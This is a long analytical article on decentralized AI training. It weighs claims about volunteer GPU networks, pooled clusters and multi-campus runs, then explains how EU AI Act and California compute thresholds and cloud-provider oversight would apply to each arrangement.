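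Its example of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is better than Bitcoin because Ethereum paid people to mine with GPUs until 2022. Gensyn says several million took part. A volunteer run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 300,000 good gaming cards, so Ethereum is strong evidence that payment can attract enough GPUs of roughly the right kind.

It is weaker evidence that those GPUs could have trained a model. Many had much less memory than the 24 gigabytes Pluralis required, and commercial mining farms owned some of them. Gensyn's figures are also hard to reconcile. Gensyn puts Ethereum's peak consumption at 70 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 gigawatts on average, but several million GPUs at 250 watts each would draw only one or two gigawatts. Either the electricity figure is too high or there were far more GPUs than that.

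The claims by Brukhman, Long and Gensyn are also less independent than they look. CoinFund's *Around the Block* names Gensyn and Pluralis among the firm's portfolio companies, and Long's essay thanks Brukhman for feedback on a draft. These ties don't make the claims wrong, but they mean that the agreement among them adds little evidence.

### A quarter of America's home PCs

In June 2026 the technology commentator Brian Roemmele claimed that a quarter of US home PCs would match Anthropic's computing power. He put their combined speed at 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s. An exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and an H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵, so the conversion is simple:

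(1.25 to 2.5) × 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁵ = 1,250 to 2,500 H100s

Matching Anthropic would take roughly a million H100s or more. New Carlisle alone has the equivalent of 700,000, which is 280 to 560 times Roemmele's total. One to two million H100s would supply 1,000 to 2,000 exaFLOP/s, so the error is close to a factor of a thousand. It may come from confusing one unit prefix with the next.

But Roemmele's total for home PCs is probably too low. By Gensyn's figures, Folding@home got 2.4 exaFLOP/s from 2 million devices, or 1.2 trillion FLOP/s from each. If Americans own 100 million home PCs (an illustrative number), a quarter of them would supply 30 exaFLOP/s at that rate. That is about as much computing power as 30,000 H100s provide, or 4% of New Carlisle's.

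The number of PCs matters much less than the number with a powerful graphics card. Kryś and colleagues calculate that about 280,000 GPUs did some 94% of the arithmetic at Folding@home's peak, though the project also had 4.8 million CPUs. If one in a hundred of the 25 million PCs had an RTX 4090 or 5090, those 250,000 cards would have the combined rated speed of about 48,000 H100s. That would almost be enough for the hypothetical volunteer run of 10²⁶ FLOP, if every owner took part and left their PC on for 100 days.

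Home computers may therefore have more unused capacity than Roemmele's figure implies, though still far less than Anthropic has. These estimates concern rated speed and don't show that the machines could train a model together.

### Big companies' research as evidence for community training

Brukhman also cites Google DeepMind's work on decentralized methods. Epoch AI explains this research differently, saying the methods can help large companies reuse older hardware and cope with faults. It expects such companies to keep avoiding training over the public internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. Google's interest is therefore evidence that the methods are useful, but not that Google expects competition from home computers.

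IBTimes UK's *From Centralised Data Centers to Decentralised AI Training* draws the same kind of unsupported conclusion from DiLoCo. It reports that DiLoCo matched conventional training in experiments and concludes that this "made training viable outside controlled data-center environments". But the original experiment used only eight replicas of a small model, and it did not test machines too small to hold the model or contributors who cheat. Later runs by Prime Intellect and Nous Research offer better support, but they relied on servers and an organiser, so they don't show training "without relying on centralised infrastructure".

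Gensyn ends its case for edge devices with a remark by Google researchers that distributed training "may allow simpler infrastructure buildouts" and so make more computing power available. The remark comes from their paper on DiPaCo, a method that builds a model from blocks and has each worker train one path through them. Workers exchange only the blocks their paths share. Each worker holds only part of the model, so the method could suit smaller machines. But the remark is about building infrastructure, so it applies most directly to companies that build data centres.

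The online magazine Aigazine presents Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design and Nvidia's two-site test as breakthroughs for "decentralized AI training". It refers to companies building the sites and doesn't claim that volunteers could do the same. But it describes the results as support for training "across continents", when both concern distances within the United States. It also suggests that developers could use sites with fibre already in place, whereas Epoch AI's estimate includes the cost of laying it. The design would cost around $240 billion and presumably belong to a single company, but a reader who knows the term from Pluralis could easily take the article as good news for people with gaming PCs.

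### Dismissals that go too far

Transformer's sceptical article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, loosely defines "decentralized training" as any run split across "multiple servers or data centers". Kryś and colleagues cite it as an example of terms being used interchangeably. Its argument is careful and more precise than this definition, because it distinguishes between networks of ordinary computers and groups of data centres. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. The article treats training across several small data centres as a real possibility.

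Erdil's conclusion has held up, since the largest volunteer run so far used about 1/1,200 of the compute of Llama 3.1. His reason now looks weaker, because Pluralis-8B kept training over ordinary connections while machines joined and left, and the shortage of suitable machines has become at least as large an obstacle as the one he cited.

Transformer is less convincing about outsiders with larger machines. It cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued that only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply a frontier run. But a coalition can also rent data centres. The article also says that splitting a large run across small data centres would require huge amounts of fibre between them. That is true if the sites synchronise after every batch, as in a conventional multi-campus run. But with low-communication training, Di-PS spent less than 6% of its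 training time coordinating up to nine clusters, and Core Automation needed only 25 gigabits per second.

Both of those runs came after the article, which had described DiLoCo as a promising way around the problem. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to spread out, although Erdil stressed how little anyone knew about it. INTELLECT-2 supported the warning within months, when it used more than 800 nodes to generate a model's attempts.

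Some advocates attribute much more sweeping claims to critics they don't name. Long writes of a "consensus view" that decentralized training is infeasible, and Gensyn refers to "most critics". Readers can also reach such a view by taking Epoch AI's figures out of context, although Epoch AI doesn't draw that conclusion.

The figure most open to misuse is the estimate that a run the size of DeepSeek v3 would take 5,000 years over home connections. Epoch AI uses it to show why plain data parallelism fails, then explains how other methods avoid the problem. The table repeats the calculation for faster links and less frequent exchanges, counting only communication time.

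| | Link speed | Exchange after every batch | Exchange once in 500 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical home upload** | 60 megabits per second | 5,300 years | 11 years |
| **Slowest link in INTELLECT-1** | 500 megabits per second | 640 years | 1.3 years |
| **Fastest link in INTELLECT-1** | 4 gigabits per second | 80 years | 58 days |
| **Core Automation's link** | 25 gigabits per second | 13 years | 9 days |

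The last column is optimistic because nobody has shown that a model this large would train well with 500 batches between exchanges. However, the table leaves out compression, which would shorten every time in it. Either way, the 5,000-year figure doesn't indicate what pooled clusters could do. It is still a reason to doubt that volunteers could train such a model if each held a full replica, though no home PC could hold a model that size.

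The small size of volunteer-trained models can be misleading in the same way. Long told Fortune (2025) that most attempts at decentralized training require every computer to download the whole model. This limits the size of the model that a network of small machines can train, but it doesn't restrict a coalition whose members each bring a cluster.

The thousandfold gap that Epoch AI found in 2025 reflects the resources organisers had managed to gather, not the limits of the technology. Most of the gap is due to money, since a pooled run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $255 million. Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that independent partners would raise that sum and stay together, because no coalition has yet done so.

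### How far the arrangements blur together

Advocates can reply that methods do move from one arrangement to another. DeepMind published DiLoCo in 2023, and within three years start-ups had used it or methods derived from it on rented servers around the world. This shows that research by large companies can be relevant to outsiders, but a method's results carry over only as far as the number of replicas and the size of the machines are similar.

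They can also point to the pace of progress. In 2024, Long could cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and two years later his company trained one of 8.6 billion. Brukhman says critics first called such training impossible, then expensive, then too small. There have also been setbacks. Citing Prime Intellect, Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that the start-ups aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect then chose a centralized setting for a larger run, INTELLECT-3. That choice doesn't prove that a decentralized run would have failed.

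A deeper objection is that the categories are artificial. Many of the "volunteers" in Pluralis-8B probably rented servers, and the operator supplied the first and last stages and about two-thirds of the arithmetic. The same RTX 4090 can be in a home one month and in a commercial rack the next. If a volunteer network can include hosted servers and a pooled run can include individuals, the difference between them seems to be one of degree.

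The start-up SPAN may further blur the line between volunteer networks and data centres by putting data-centre hardware at people's homes under a single operator. According to Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026), it plans to install thousands of small units with liquid-cooled Nvidia server GPUs, starting with a trial in 100 homes. Homeowners would get subsidised electricity and internet access. SPAN would manage the units as one fleet and could slow down less urgent work or move it elsewhere, according to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* SPAN offers the units for AI work in general, so the plan is not evidence that they could train a large model together.

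Such cases show that the labels don't always fit, but the differences behind them still matter. A GPU's memory and connection speed affect training more than whether it sits in a garage or a warehouse. Ownership matters for other reasons, such as whether someone can withdraw the machine partway through a run. A mixed run can also provide separate evidence about each of its parts, as Pluralis-8B does for its middle and outer stages.

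### Questions to ask about a new claim

1. What was the smallest machine that could join, and how many worked at the same time? Totals for a whole run can be several times higher, and counts of downloads or requests to join say even less.
2. How fast were the links between machines, and how often did they exchange updates? "Over the internet" covers both a home connection and a data-centre link a hundred times as fast.
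3. Who owned the hardware, who paid for it, and how much of the work did the organiser do?
4. How many FLOP did the run use? A high parameter count may belong to a test that stopped after two days.
5. If the evidence comes from another field, did those machines have to exchange results while they worked? Folding@home's volunteers and Bitcoin's miners did not.
6. Does the conclusion concern the same kind of owner, machine and link as the evidence? If not, ask what experiment or payment would connect the two, and whether anyone has tried it.

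## What each arrangement means for regulators

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that large training runs are few and easy to detect. This has mostly been true so far, because a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips, and governments can find the buildings, the power connections and the companies that pay for them. Decentralized training could weaken the assumption, but how much depends on the arrangement. A regulator has to know that a large run is under way and find someone who is accountable for it or can stop it.

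### A company with several campuses

Splitting a run across a company's own campuses hardly changes the regulator's position. One developer still buys the chips, signs the power contracts, applies for the permits and arranges the fibre. Epoch AI considers such runs easy to track, whether they use a few massive sites or a larger number of smaller ones. Heim and Pilz similarly told Transformer that a government could follow a technology giant's chip purchases however many buildings the chips are in.

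A rule that counted each site separately would also cover every site in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. The smallest would hold about 3% of the GPUs and perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is 150 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and 15 times the one in California's law on frontier models. In a smaller multi-campus run, one site's share might fall below a threshold, but the developer knows the total and a regulator can ask for it.

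### Owners and landlords of pooled clusters

A pooled run involves more parties, and most of them get their computing power from a provider that keeps records. According to Transformer, cloud companies collect data on their clients' usage and network traffic, so they know who is renting large amounts of computing power. Public supercomputing centres know even more, because researchers have to apply for time. EuroHPC JU publishes its awards, including the machine and the number of hours. The governments that fund a project like BOOM would therefore know about a joint run before it started, although they would be supervising their own project.

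Commercial pools are harder to oversee. Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only its own part. This concern applies to pooled clusters and to a single company renting from several providers, as Core Automation probably did. It does not apply to a company that uses its own campuses, and it barely applies to home computers, which have no cloud provider.

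Kryś and colleagues think providers would need to share information to notice such runs, and that work on customer checks is moving too slowly. Heim and Pilz were more confident and suggested a government programme for sharing this information. The two views are compatible, because Heim and Pilz's optimism depends on a programme that has yet to be set up. Kryś and colleagues are also unsure how likely anyone is to divide a run for this purpose. The known pooled runs were not divided for this purpose, since their organisers publicised them to attract participants and investors.

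A second concern is that powerful models will spread to more people. For pretraining, this concern also applies most to pooled clusters, because they have produced the strongest models of any internet project. Volunteers could contribute more to later training, which Kryś and colleagues consider particularly well suited to slow connections. They think the spread of powerful models would matter most if the companies that now release their models openly stopped doing so.

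Kryś and colleagues recommend judging these projects by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what is already available. By that measure, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, since it is only about as good as an open model from 2023. They take no position on whether the spread of decentralized models is good overall, but point out that it could reduce the concentration of power and allow training on private data that never leaves its owner. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and defences improve.

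### Volunteers and the operator of their network

A regulator could hardly supervise hundreds of GPU owners individually, and doing so would achieve little. Each contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one of the model's seven stages, so none of them could have tested the whole model. It makes more sense to hold responsible whoever writes the software, admits the machines and publishes the result.

Kryś and colleagues' third concern is that some future network may have nobody in this position. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants would check one another's work, replace failed machines and merge their updates without a central server. An authority would then have no obvious party to hold accountable and no clear point at which to stop the run. Openly released models are less of a problem in this respect because running them at scale still takes expensive hardware, usually in data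 centres.

This concern applies most to volunteer networks, but the largest one so far depended heavily on its operator. Pluralis decided which machines could join Pluralis-8B and ran the first and last stages itself. If Pluralis had switched off its own machines, training would have stopped immediately.

Covenant-72B, a pooled run, relied on a validator to choose the updates and on Cloudflare to store them, though no single party owned essential stages of the model. Without the validator, the peers would have had no agreed set of updates to merge. The validator and Cloudflare had less control than Pluralis did, because a validator and a storage company are easier to replace than two stages of the model. An authority could still have identified and approached both parties.

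Stopping a run also doesn't necessarily get rid of the model. If both runs had been stopped halfway, only Pluralis would have had a complete copy of Pluralis-8B, while about twenty peers would each have kept a full copy of Covenant-72B. In this respect the volunteer network was easier to control than the pooled run, even though it had more participants and smaller machines. The difference disappears once an organiser releases the finished model for anyone to download.

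Two runs are not enough to show that every network must have a responsible party. Pluralis moved some of the work away from the centre in Pluralis-13B, but a company still organised the run.

### How the EU's threshold treats joint training

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

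The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the change to practical problems such as missing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Neither concerns the compute threshold, which is probably still 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover joint training. When a consortium has several individuals or organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the EU market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. More generally, a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based.

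By this reading, the provider of Covenant-72B would most likely be Covenant AI, and the provider of Pluralis-8B would be Pluralis. Someone who only lent or rented out a GPU for the run probably would not count as a provider. The case of three national laboratories with a joint office is harder, since either the office or the coalition could be the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

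The guidelines also tell providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the compute behind any weights that a developer merges or averages, as in low-communication training. If 20 partners each contributed 10²⁴ FLOP to one model, the total of 2 × 10²⁵ would put it over the threshold, although no partner came near it alone. Dividing a run among owners or cloud providers therefore does not change the legal duties, even if it makes the total harder for an outsider to check.

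The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute of a large run before it begins. The organiser can do this even when anyone can join, because the organiser chooses the size of the model and the amount of text, and the total can be calculated using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. A shortage of peers, as in Covenant-72B, means more rounds of training but not more compute per token.

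Rejected work is a less settled matter. Covenant-72B's validator left out about 30% of the updates that peers submitted. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data that the developer then discards, but they don't count failed experiments, and a rejected update has something in common with both. Counting the rejected updates would raise the run's total by over 40%, which is more than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. This would only matter for a run close to the threshold, and no internet run has come close:

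| | Arrangement | Compute | Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pluralis-8B** | Volunteer network | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 1/325 |
| **Covenant-72B** | Pooled clusters | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/21 |
| **Di-PS** | One provider's own clusters | Up to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About a third |
| **Llama 3.1** | One company's cluster | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 times |

A pooled run could cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. Under the same assumptions as the hypothetical 10²⁶ FLOP run, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,700 B200s for 100 days and cost about $25 million. If the compute used in pooled runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, it would reach the threshold in early 2028, or in late 2029 at the slower rate of the past two years.

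Lighter duties begin at a much lower level of compute. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a language-generating model is general-purpose, and the provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant-72B is above this level, while Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 are below it. Covenant-72B's provider would have these duties if it supplied the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

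The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after enforcement began, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers work best against a company with customers and revenue in Europe, and would have less effect on a coordinator with little money whose model is already on thousands of computers.

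### California's higher threshold

California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes after the original run. No training run over the internet has used even a hundredth of that amount.

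The law covers developers that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The organiser of a joint run fits this description well because it initiates the training. A partner that supplies one of nine clusters fits less clearly, and someone who lends a gaming card hardly fits at all.

A compute threshold this high can miss a very capable model, even one that a single company trained in one place. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below this one.

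### Which runs are beyond the reach of data-centre rules

Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect, at least where enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres. This conclusion applies to training over the internet but not to multi-campus runs, which use some of the largest data centres in the world.

It does hold for volunteer networks, though their models are small so far. An inspector of large data centres would have missed most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B, but the run used less than a third of the compute at which the EU's lightest duties normally begin.

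How easily a regulator could find a pooled cluster run depends on the size of the partners. The GPUs of a minimum-size Covenant-72B peer draw about eight kilowatts, so a search for large sites would miss them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to notice. It would need about nine clusters of 2,000 B200s, and the GPUs in each would draw about two megawatts. That is a tiny fraction of New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts, but 2,000 B200s is a large enough order that the chip seller or the building's owner would know the customer. A government could therefore learn more from cloud companies and chip sellers than from inspecting the biggest sites.

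The EU's rules depend less on where training happens, because they apply to whoever supplies the finished model. Their weakness is that the Commission relies on the provider to report its compute. A single company can usually calculate the figure from its own records, but a coordinator may have to rely partly on its partners' reports.

Kryś and colleagues think compute remains just as important with low-communication training, which changes how developers can use chips but not how many they need. The largest companies can also adopt any method that works. The researchers therefore expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, and suggest that governments also consider the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of GPU memory. The networking suggestion is most relevant to pooled clusters, where the links between sites can be slow but the GPUs within each server still need fast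 connections, and would make little difference to a volunteer with a single gaming card.
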